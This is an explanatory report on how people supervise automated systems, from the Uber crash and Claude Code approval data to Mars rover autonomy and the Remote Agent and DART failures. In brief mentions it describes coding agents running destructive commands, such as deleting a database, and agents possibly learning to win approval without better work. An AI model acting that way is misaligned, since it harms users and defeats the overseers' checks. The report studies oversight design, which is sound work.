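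On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat who could take control. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and describes it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

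The car's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 45 mph, fast enough to cover about 110 metres in that time. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, braking within the limits Uber had set could not prevent the crash. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking in that situation and relied on the operator to intervene. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

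The operator was looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. An NTSB official quoted by Transport Topics said she had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, the final time for five seconds. The operator looked up about one second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator probably could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Arizona's weak oversight of testing contributed, as did the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

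The operator chose to use a phone at the wheel, which Uber prohibited, but Uber had made it easier for this to go unnoticed. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the company originally put two safety drivers in each car and encouraged them to report colleagues who broke the rules. It switched to one driver in October 2017, five months before the crash. Uber had a policy of randomly checking camera footage, but couldn't give investigators records of when anyone had checked for phone use.

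Uber's arrangement therefore depended on one person paying attention during the few seconds when the crash could have been avoided. After the crash, Uber let Volvo's warning and emergency braking work while its own system was driving. The NTSB judged that this reduced the risk, because a second safeguard could act even if the operator was looking away.

### How people supervise coding agents

The best data on how people supervise AI agents come from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

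Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 to show how users' supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

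The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. People also appeared to be less involved in harder tasks. Among customers who connected their own software to Claude, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

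Anthropic interprets the change as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when needed. The interruptions support this reading, because we would expect experienced users to interrupt less often if they had stopped paying attention.

However, the interruption rate doesn't measure how many problems users missed. Someone who stops an agent ten times may have caught ten of eleven serious mistakes or ten of a hundred. Users made only 32% of interruptions to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, and 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input, and that the product required approval by default, so new users had not necessarily chosen to check every step. People who dislike the agent may also quit long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting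 group.

Watching an agent makes sense when its mistakes develop slowly and people can undo them. A programmer can let an agent write code for ten minutes, notice that it has misunderstood the task, and discard the work. But watching would not have saved the PocketOS database, which an agent deleted with a single command. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible, so users could check those beforehand and watch the rest less closely.

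### A test with planted commands

Anthropic later measured directly whether people notice dangerous actions and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that a separate AI classifier would replace most permission prompts. Users had been approving 97% of those prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% deserved rejection.

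In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions.

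At least for these commands, keeping the human reviewers alongside the classifier would have added very little. The reviewers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

The experiment may understate how careful people are with their own work, because the testers used an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not what the test was measuring, and this might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It says business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code.

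Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the sessions were not a random sample, users may choose different modes for different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

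### Can people still supervise effectively?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the usual way of supervising AI agents makes people worse at it, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while following the agent's plan, remembering what it has done and predicting what each new action might cause. This is tiring, so people take shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Over time they also lose the skills they need to judge the work properly.

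Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat user approval as success, a tired user who approves a confident summary without checking it rewards the agent for writing more like it. The agent could then learn to get approval more easily without doing better work. They present this as a possible feedback loop and don't show that it has happened.

The evidence cited for weakening human supervision is uneven. The research on older kinds of automation goes back decades, but some of the newer evidence consists of users' own accounts of losing concentration. There are also early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but these don't show that the same people would be worse at supervising an agent.

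One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise a series of actions as it works. The finding that practice doesn't cure complacency supports this reply. But Anthropic's users did adapt in one way: they interrupted the agent more often as they approved fewer actions.

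Another objection is that better-aligned agents will make careful supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on human preferences can't be a complete solution because people often prefer fluent and agreeable answers to accurate ones. The catch-rate formula partly supports the objection, because a sufficiently reliable agent is safer even with no reviewer. But that advantage can disappear if people then give the agent a bigger job, as the refund company did.

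Mitchell and colleagues don't want to abandon human supervision. They want companies to design it around what people can do. Among other things, they recommend that companies:

- ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
- group related actions so that people can judge them together;
- give reviewers breaks and regular practice at doing the work without AI;
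- assign reviews to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the result.

Some evidence suggests that users pay more attention when reviews are better placed. Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of requests to approve individual actions, but 39% of the agent's plans. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and users can compare them with what they wanted. However, users may reject a safe plan because it doesn't suit them, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also points out that someone who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later action. For example, a plan to delete old test files may be sensible even if the agent then enters the wrong folder name.

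In the older experiments, people detected failures well when monitoring was their only task, and those who had other work did better when the system's reliability varied. This suggests that companies should give reviewers time set aside only for reviewing and avoid long runs of identical approvals. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) instead focuses on helping people locate and define an agent's errors without reading everything it did.

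These findings are encouraging but indirect. A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to different arrangements, plant known errors in real work, and compare how many each group stopped in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that researchers should measure whether people detect problems, intervene well and recover from the damage, rather than whether an approval button exists.

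Companies can use planted errors to check their own reviewers too, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 90%, although with so few errors the true rate could be from about 78% to 97%. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. A company can partly avoid this loss of trust by telling reviewers that some errors are tests and revealing each one afterwards.

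Even a well-rested reviewer with good tools can't stop a failure that is over in seconds. Bainbridge thought such failures required a reliable automatic response. She concluded that if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

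## Why spacecraft must act alone and what they gain by it

People on Earth can't stop a Mars rover from hitting a rock because its pictures reach them many minutes late. Space engineers have therefore had to build the kind of automatic responses Bainbridge recommended for failures that happen too fast for people to handle.

### Light time and lost contact

The time a radio signal takes to travel between Earth and a spacecraft is its **light time**:

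light time = distance / speed of light

Mars is 225 million km from Earth on average, according to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Light covers about 300,000 km a second, so a signal takes 12.5 minutes to travel that far, and a question and its answer take 25. The distance changes as the planets move, and in December 2025 it was 362 million km, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

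| Destination | Distance | Light time | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars, average | 225 million km | 12.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Mars, December 2025 | 362 million km | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Jupiter, average | 780 million km | 43 minutes | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| Saturn, average | 1,430 million km | 1 hour 20 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |

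In the formula for the loss from a continuing fault, T was the time between the first wrong action and the stop. For a spacecraft controlled from Earth, T can't be shorter than the time a radio signal takes to reach Earth and a command takes to return. Perseverance, the car-sized rover that landed on Mars in February 2021, covers about 93 metres an hour when it steers itself. If it turned towards a cliff when Mars was at its average distance from Earth, it would travel another 39 metres before a command to stop could arrive. At the distance in December 2025, it would travel 62 metres.

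The rover could instead stop every 15 metres and wait for approval. Each stretch would take about 10 minutes to drive and at least 25 minutes to approve, which would cut the rover's average speed to about 26 metres an hour. Even that speed would require a constant radio link and drivers who answered instantly.

No Mars mission is in constant contact with Earth. An orbiter loses contact whenever it passes behind the planet, and about every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars. IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed A Marathon On Mars* reports that the rover stood still for about a month in the winter of 2025–26 because the Sun was disrupting radio signals, which made sending commands risky. NASA also describes sending the rover longer plans to cover its operators' weekends and holidays, including a three-day plan in which it drove 509.75 metres without any intervention.

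Some events are over before anyone on Earth learns that they have begun. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes. At the average distance, when engineers receive the signal that a lander has entered the atmosphere, it has already been on the ground for more than five minutes, intact or in pieces. The final approach to a small asteroid also leaves little time for corrections from Earth. In 2022, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos. According to Stahl (2025), in *Exploration on autopilot*, an onboard algorithm commanded the spacecraft by itself for the whole final phase. (The mission shares the acronym DART with the unrelated spacecraft that could not receive commands in flight.)

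Distance also limits how much data a spacecraft can send back to Earth. Stahl estimates that one instrument on a Europa lander might collect 40 times more data in a minute than the lander could transmit in its lifetime. The spacecraft has to choose what to send, because people on Earth can't choose among measurements they haven't received.

### Levels of spacecraft autonomy

*Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes six levels, modelled on those for cars and aircraft. The lowest includes **safe mode**, a minimal, stable state that a spacecraft enters after a fault while it waits for instructions.

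| Level | What the spacecraft does | What people on the ground do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enters safe mode when something goes wrong | Analyse every situation and command every action |
| 1 | Also reports on its own condition and surroundings | Check the reports and command every action |
| 2 | Also forecasts risks and proposes remedies | Approve or change the remedies and start every action |
| 3 | Carries out its own remedies and proposes mission plans | Approve the mission plans |
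| 4 | Makes and carries out mission plans, then reports | Monitor its decisions regularly and help plan new missions |
| 5 | Also sets its own mission aims, and reports on request | Check occasionally |

Many missions don't fit a single level. A satellite that follows a list of commands and enters safe mode after a fault belongs at level 0. Perseverance steers around rocks on its own, which is typical of level 3, but people still decide where it goes and what it studies. DART's final approach resembled level 4, but only for the task of hitting an asteroid that people had chosen. The Remote Agent experiment of 1999, in which software briefly planned and ran a spacecraft's activities, came close to level 4 for a broader set of tasks. According to Stahl, every active mission relies on human control, so none is at level 5.

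At level 3, people approve a spacecraft's mission plans but not its responses to faults. Engineers can therefore automate urgent responses and still require human approval for decisions that can wait. At level 4, people monitor the spacecraft, but if it were near Saturn, they would learn of its actions more than an hour later. They can supervise it only if it works slowly enough for them to intervene in time.

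Baker and Phillips deliberately leave out how complex the task and the surroundings are. A satellite that switches to a spare battery and a rover that crosses a boulder field could both carry out remedies they chose themselves, but far more can go wrong with the rover.

### How a rover finds its way

People on Earth choose the rover's destination and general route. Its navigation software, called AutoNav or ENav, handles the details in a repeating cycle.

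1. The rover photographs the ground ahead with two cameras mounted side by side.
2. Software compares the two pictures, calculates how far away each point is and builds a map of the ground's height.
3. It lists candidate paths across the map and ranks them by how promising they look.
4. A slower program called ACE checks whether the highest-ranked paths are safe. If they all fail, ENav continues down the list until it finds one that passes.
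5. The rover drives along the chosen path and plans the next stretch while its wheels are still turning.
6. It compares new pictures with earlier ones to measure how far it has really moved, because its wheels can slip. Engineers call this visual odometry.

The distance calculation in the second step relies on the fact that a nearby rock shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one:

z = f × b / d

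Here z is the distance to the rock, b is the gap between the cameras, f is the focal length in pixels, and d is the number of pixels by which the rock shifts. Suppose b is 0.4 metres and f is 2,000 pixels. A rock that shifts by 80 pixels is 10 metres away, and one that shifts by 16 pixels is 50 metres away. If the software gets the shift wrong by one pixel, it misplaces the nearer rock by about 13 cm and the farther one by about 3 metres. Distant ground is therefore much harder to map accurately. ENav looks only about 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*.

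The third and fourth steps separate finding a good path from deciding whether it is safe. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* proposes better ways to rank the paths, so that ENav spends less time on paths that ACE will reject. If ACE still has to approve the chosen path, a bad ranking slows the rover but doesn't send it over a rock.

When ENav can't find a safe path, the rover stops and waits for instructions. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone et al., 2025) counts most of these stops as normal, because the rover has avoided an obstacle nobody knew about. ENav has no other way to reach its goal, whereas a coding agent that gets stuck may look for a more destructive command, as Grigorev's did.

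NASA says the software detects large rocks and steep slopes well but can't detect sand, so people mark sandy areas as "keep-out zones" before the drive. Anthropic reports that Spirit, an earlier rover, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

In the spring of 2024, Perseverance reached ground where the settings of its AutoNav driving software were too cautious to be useful. Engineers had limited the software to slopes of up to 16 degrees, based on how a test rover performed in pure sand. For two months the rover met steeper slopes and denser rocks, so people had to plan its path. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers later loosened the limits after running simulations to check that this would not harm the rover's overall performance. They gave the software more freedom only when the rover had been driving for three years and they had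 a specific reason to make the change.

Small errors in the rover's estimate of its position also add up over a longer drive. Maimone and colleagues describe a new system, global localization, that matches the rover's pictures to a map made from orbit. It runs on a fast commercial chip that lacks the usual protection against radiation, and engineers found at least 46 unreliable bits in the chip's memory. They blocked off the faulty areas and made the program run more than once. The rover accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 cm. On February 2, 2026, the first attempt failed, the next two gave identical answers, and the rover updated its position.

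This check works because a random memory fault is unlikely to produce the same wrong answer twice. It wouldn't catch a mistake in the program or the map, because every run would have the same mistake. Copies of one AI model can share an error in the same way.

### How much of the driving is autonomous

The mission team counts over 90% of Perseverance's driving as autonomous. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) compares this with about 6.2% for Curiosity, which landed in 2012. But the 90% includes driving in which people chose the path. Verma and colleagues break down the distance Perseverance drove up to September 2024.

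| Who chose the path | What the rover did | Share of distance | Counted as autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rover | Mapped the ground and steered around hazards | 75.1% | Yes |
| People | Mapped the ground and stopped if it found a hazard | 0.6% | Yes |
| People | Mapped the ground but ignored the map | 15.3% | Yes |
| People | Did not map the ground | 9.2% | No |

The first three rows add up to 91%, but in the third the rover followed the path sent from Earth regardless of what its map showed, so most people would not call that self-driving. The rover steered itself in about 75%, which is still about twelve times Curiosity's share. Maimone and colleagues give almost the same figure, 75.28%, for all driving up to December 11, 2025.

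Better hardware explains much of the change. Perseverance has a second computer that takes milliseconds to process the images the rover uses to measure its movement and map the ground. This lets the rover plan as it drives. Up to December 2025, it averaged 93 metres an hour when it steered itself and 82 when it followed a path sent from Earth without reacting to hazards.

Since the speeds are similar, most of the gain comes from driving farther on each plan. A planner on Earth can safely send the rover only as far as its pictures show, but AutoNav can keep going by taking new pictures along the way. Verma and colleagues report that the rover averaged about 130 metres a day over 143 AutoNav drives, compared with 43 metres over 35 drives in the two months when people had to guide it. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because people took over where the ground was difficult. No one has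 compared identical rovers with and without AutoNav on the same terrain.

JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reports that Perseverance crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time that earlier NASA rovers would have needed. On June 19, 2025, it drove 411.7 metres, more than any rover had driven in one Martian day, and steered itself for 403 of them. Its longest drive without human review is 699.9 metres, according to IFLScience's *Perseverance Sets A New Land Speed Record On Mars*.

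In June 2026 Perseverance became the second rover to cover the length of a marathon on Mars. It took five years and four months, while Opportunity had needed 11 years and two months (JPL, *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars*, 2026). Autonomy explains only part of the difference. Maimone and colleagues also credit a mission strategy that allows long drives between sampling sites.

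### How software chooses what to study

A rover often arrives somewhere new when nobody on Earth can tell it what to look at. Unless it can choose targets itself, it has to send pictures to Earth, wait for scientists to choose a rock, and study that rock in a later plan. By then the team may want the rover to move on.

Stahl writes that every NASA Mars rover since Opportunity has carried software that can choose some targets itself. The software examines a wide picture of the scene and decides which spots to photograph in detail. Curiosity and Perseverance can also use a system called AEGIS to aim other instruments. Scientists tell the software beforehand what kind of target they want, such as pale rocks above a certain size. The software then finds the rocks in the picture, measures their visible features, ranks them against the request and points an instrument at the best match.

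The alternative to choosing targets on board is to aim the instrument in a fixed direction before anyone has seen the ground. Suppose, for illustration, that the wanted rock covers a quarter of the area. Of 100 blind measurements, about 25 would hit it. If software recognises the rock correctly nine times out of ten, about 90 would. Target selection is most valuable where the wanted material is rare, because blind measurements would usually miss it.

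When a rover chooses a poor target, it usually loses only some time and energy. Scientists can see from the results what it measured, and they can choose a different target the next day if the rover is still there.

Discarding data is riskier. Stahl expects two missions due for launch in 2028, Europe's Rosalind Franklin rover and NASA's Dragonfly, to use AI to summarise their measurements and select what to send to Earth. If the software discards an unfamiliar signal as noise, scientists may never learn that the signal existed, so they can't correct the software or even count its mistakes. Sending a small random sample of the rejected data would let them estimate how often this happens, but would leave less capacity for data the software rates as important.

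### Two drives that Claude planned

Perseverance drove 210 metres on December 8, 2025, and 246 metres on December 10, along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. Claude ran on Earth and never controlled the rover.

Human planners normally study pictures and terrain data, then mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, JPL's engineers gave Claude information from years of earlier driving, pictures from orbit and slope data. Claude identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a route, and criticised and revised its draft. It then wrote the commands in the rover's specialised language.

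The engineers ran those commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, a spacecraft's readings of its own condition and movements. They also compared the route with ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen. These showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers adjusted the route there before sending it. On Mars, AutoNav could still steer the rover around obstacles between the waypoints.

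JPL says the route was made "without the input of human route planners", which fits Claude's draft but not the final version. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, Claude had the capability to produce a full plan, but the engineers allowed it only to recommend one. If Claude had drawn a route over a cliff, the engineers would have had two chances to catch the mistake before the rover moved.

The long communication delay to Mars made these checks easier to fit in, because the rover normally receives its instructions in batches and a careful review on Earth need not hold up each movement. Baker and Phillips's *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) says that ground systems may be the best place to start adding autonomy to a mission, because engineers can test and adjust software faster there than on a spacecraft.

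The main benefit was saved labour. JPL's engineers estimate that Claude could halve route-planning time, according to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. Such savings could matter. Stahl puts NASA's spending on operating its science missions in the 2010s at $2.4 billion, so a 15% cut would have saved $360 million. But two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability. If half of all such plans failed, two in a row would still succeed a quarter of the time. Claude's draft also needed a correction, so the drives don't show that the engineers could safely skip their review.

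### Satellites that avoid collisions by themselves

For a satellite a few hundred kilometres above Earth, light time is only a few thousandths of a second. The pressure to automate comes from gaps in radio contact and from the sheer number of decisions. A group of n satellites contains

n × (n − 1) / 2

pairs. That makes 4,950 pairs for 100 satellites and about 50 million for 10,000. Most of these pairs never come near each other, but when operators add satellites to crowded orbits, the number of close approaches grows much faster than the number of satellites. Old satellites and debris add more.

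Large fleets increasingly handle these close approaches by themselves, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise* by Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues (2025) at the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation. The software predicts the paths of a satellite and a nearby object and estimates the chance of a collision. If the chance is too high, it calculates a small change of orbit and the satellite carries it out. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) gives SpaceX's Starlink as an example of a fleet that relies on such automation.

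These satellites act with considerable autonomy, but their software follows fixed rules and does not learn. Frakes and colleagues explain that developers lack the data to train an AI model for the job, because they don't know which of the many thousands of close approaches would have ended in a collision. Fixed rules also help with safety, since engineers can work out in advance how the software will respond to a given prediction.

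People still have to choose how much risk to accept. Suppose an operator ignores any approach with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision. If its fleet has 10,000 approaches a year just below that limit, it should expect about one collision a year. With a limit of one in a million, ignoring 10,000 approaches a year would lead to at most one collision every 100 years on average, but the satellites would have to move far more often. Every move uses fuel and makes earlier predictions of the satellite's path outdated.

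Those predictions matter to other operators too. If two satellites from different companies are due to pass 100 metres apart, and each company's software independently raises its satellite by one kilometre, they will still pass 100 metres apart, even though either move alone would have worked. The companies can prevent this by sharing their plans and agreeing on which satellite should move, but one company's fleet may not follow a rule that works within the other's.

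If Perseverance tips over, NASA loses its own rover, but debris from a satellite collision can stay in orbit for years and hit spacecraft belonging to **third parties**. These are people or organisations who may be harmed by a system but neither run it nor agreed to the risk. A fleet's operator chooses the level of collision risk at which its satellites will move, but third parties may suffer some of the harm if it chooses badly.

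## How autonomous spacecraft have failed and how their failures were contained

In April 2005, a NASA spacecraft called DART ran into the satellite it was approaching. People on the ground had noticed navigation problems hours earlier but couldn't intervene because DART had no way to receive commands. In 1999, an AI program called Remote Agent froze while flying another NASA spacecraft. Engineers stopped it, found the fault the same day and let it fly the spacecraft again three days later. Both programs had serious bugs, but only Remote Agent had an **override**, a working way for people to stop a running system or give it new commands.

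### How Remote Agent flew Deep Space 1

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies, including Remote Agent. Engineers normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands. With Remote Agent, they could send goals instead, such as photographing certain asteroids and running the engine for 90% of the coming week. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes its three main parts.

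- The **planner** turned goals into a schedule, using a written model of the spacecraft. The model stated, for example, that the ion engine needed 2,416 watts, that the spacecraft had to point in a constant direction while the engine ran, and that the engine had to be on standby before and after. The planner added tasks to an incomplete plan until the plan satisfied every such rule, which took 50 to 90 minutes.
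- The **executive** broke each task into commands and sent them to the spacecraft's ordinary software. It also maintained the conditions that the plan required. If the camera had to stay on for an hour and went off after ten minutes, the executive turned it on again.
- The **fault-diagnosis** part, called Livingstone, predicted what the sensors should read after each command. If the readings were different, it searched its model for the likeliest failure that would explain them and then for the cheapest repair.

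In one test, engineers fed Remote Agent false readings that made the camera's switch appear stuck on. The executive tried several times to turn the camera off, using repairs that Livingstone suggested. When these failed, it dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new one from the planner. The new plan left the camera on and allowed for its power use.

Engineers also limited how much harm Remote Agent could do. It controlled only some of the spacecraft's equipment, and it could run the engine for no more than 12 hours, so that the spacecraft would stay on course to reach an asteroid in July. A single command from either the ground team or the spacecraft's conventional fault-protection software could switch Remote Agent off completely. The fault-protection software would send that command if Remote Agent took too long to deal with a fault.

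With the off switch in place, Bernard and colleagues saw only two ways Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft. It could issue improper commands, or it could use too much memory, processing power or radio capacity. To check for improper commands, specialists on each part of the spacecraft reviewed the commands from test runs. To test the effect of overuse, the team had Remote Agent run a program designed to use up those resources.

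### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on May 17, 1999. About 20 hours later, the team noticed that it had not turned off the ion engine on schedule. Telemetry showed that the program was still running and had not abandoned its plan, so something must have blocked its executive. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The engineers used the executive's low-level commands to collect more information, then stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives complete. They found the cause by late afternoon.

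The executive ran several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on a processor. Two of them sent each other signals. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues show in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that one of the two repeated the following steps.

1. Check a counter to see whether a new signal has arrived.
2. If not, sleep until the next one.
3. On waking, send a signal to the other thread.

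Suppose a signal arrives just after the first step. The thread has already checked the counter and found nothing new, so it goes to sleep and misses the signal. The other thread is waiting for a signal that the first will send only after waking, so neither can ever continue. Programmers call this a **deadlock**. They can prevent it by making the check and the sleep a single operation that nothing can interrupt.

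The team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this fault, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). If conditions in space had been the same, those runs would have put the chance of a deadlock below about 0.1% per run, at 95% confidence. The failure on the first flight may have been bad luck, or the chance of a deadlock may have been much higher in space. Havelund and colleagues explain that the order in which threads take turns is very sensitive to the computer and to what else is running on it. Another 3,000 runs of the same tests would not have revealed such a difference.

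The engineers wrote a fix, but mission managers chose not to send it because there was too little time to test it. They thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in a short run. The team instead designed and tested a new six-hour experiment overnight, in about ten hours. Remote Agent completed the experiment on Friday, handling three simulated failures and meeting the remaining objectives.

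The second run also had an unplanned fault. A sensor reading was lost before it reached Remote Agent, which left the program with a wrong estimate of the engine's state. Bernard and colleagues never found out why the reading was lost, and they call it fortunate that the error was harmless. Remote Agent met all its objectives despite two real faults in about 35 hours of operation.

JPL credited Remote Agent with supplying a list of possible causes for the deadlock. Bernard and colleagues give more credit to the telemetry, which recorded messages between the program's parts and let people rule out other explanations. Remote Agent could diagnose a broken camera switch because its model included the switch, but the model did not cover timing errors in Remote Agent's own code.

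### Checking every order of events

A computer could run two threads of ten steps each in 184,756 different orders. A test tries only one of these orders, and repeated tests may keep trying the same few. A **model checker** is a program that explores every state that a simplified version, or model, of the software can reach, and reports any sequence of steps that breaks a stated rule. It doesn't have to follow all 184,756 orders separately, because many of them lead to the same states. Model checking is one kind of **formal verification**, which uses mathematics to establish whether software obeys a rule in every case the model covers.

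In 1997, two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues applied a model checker called SPIN to part of Remote Agent's executive. They spent about 12 person-weeks reducing some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and about a week checking it. SPIN found five errors, and the developers agreed that testing would probably have missed them. One of the errors, a check followed by an interruptible sleep, was the same mistake that later caused the deadlock in a different part of the code.

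After the 1997 study, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight. Nobody ran the model checker on it, because the study was meant to evaluate the method rather than to approve Remote Agent for flight.

After the deadlock, the model-checking group set out to find the fault over a weekend without help from the Remote Agent team. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others built a simplified version of those lines without being told where the error might be, and their model checker had found the deadlock by Sunday morning. The search was not entirely blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997.

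This is good evidence that model checking can find rare timing faults, but weaker evidence that it could have covered all of Remote Agent. The 1997 study covered only part of one component, and the researchers simplified the code by hand without proving that the simpler version preserved every error.

### How DART hit its target

The DART spacecraft (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) had to approach the satellite MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it without help. Both orbited Earth, so a radio signal could have reached them in a fraction of a second. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains that the project gave DART no way to receive commands because it considered the omission "philosophically consistent" with demonstrating autonomy.

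DART's navigation software predicted its position and speed, then adjusted the prediction using measurements from its sensors. A simplified version, for position alone, is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is called the gain. If K is 1, the software relies entirely on the measurement, and if K is 0, it ignores the measurement. Suppose an incorrect speed makes the prediction drift by 0.6 metres every second, and the software corrects the prediction once a second. With a gain of 0.1, the gap between prediction and measurement levels off at 6 metres. With a gain of 0.01, it would grow to 60 metres. If the software restarts whenever the gap reaches 50 metres, it will restart repeatedly with a gain of 0.01 but not with a gain of 0.1.

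Something similar happened on DART, although its real software was more complicated.

1. The predicted and measured positions differed so much that the software reset itself and started again from the measurements of its main GPS receiver.
2. That receiver's speed measurement was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, so each reset introduced the same error.
3. Engineers had lowered the gain late in development. The software therefore couldn't correct the error before the gap became too large again, and it reset about once every three minutes.
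4. DART kept firing its thrusters in response to the false navigation data, which wasted propellant.
5. To start measuring its exact distance from MUBLCOM, DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere 200 metres behind the satellite. The sphere had a radius of 6.3 metres, and DART missed it by less than 2 metres.
6. DART's close-range sensor still measured the satellite's direction accurately, so the spacecraft steered straight towards MUBLCOM without an accurate measure of how far away it was.

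DART had a collision-avoidance system, which activated 1 minute 23 seconds before impact. But the system relied on the same faulty position and speed data as the guidance system. At the moment of the collision, those data showed DART 130 metres from MUBLCOM and retreating at 0.3 metres a second, when it was actually moving towards the satellite at 1.5 metres a second. If DART had held that speed since the system activated, it would have been about 125 metres away at activation, so a system with accurate data might have had room to stop it.

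The collision did not seriously damage MUBLCOM, which returned to normal after its computer reset itself. DART had been in space for less than 11 hours of a planned 24. The mission cost $110 million, and DART met none of its 14 objectives for operating near the satellite.

People could have stopped this chain of events at several points. The team knew about the GPS bug but never installed the correction. Its simulator modelled the receiver's speed measurements as perfect, so preflight tests couldn't reveal the problem. The specification required the software to tolerate a speed error of 2 metres a second, but it couldn't tolerate an error of 0.6. Pressure to launch on schedule kept engineers from properly testing the lower gain. They analysed what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not if it kept working badly.

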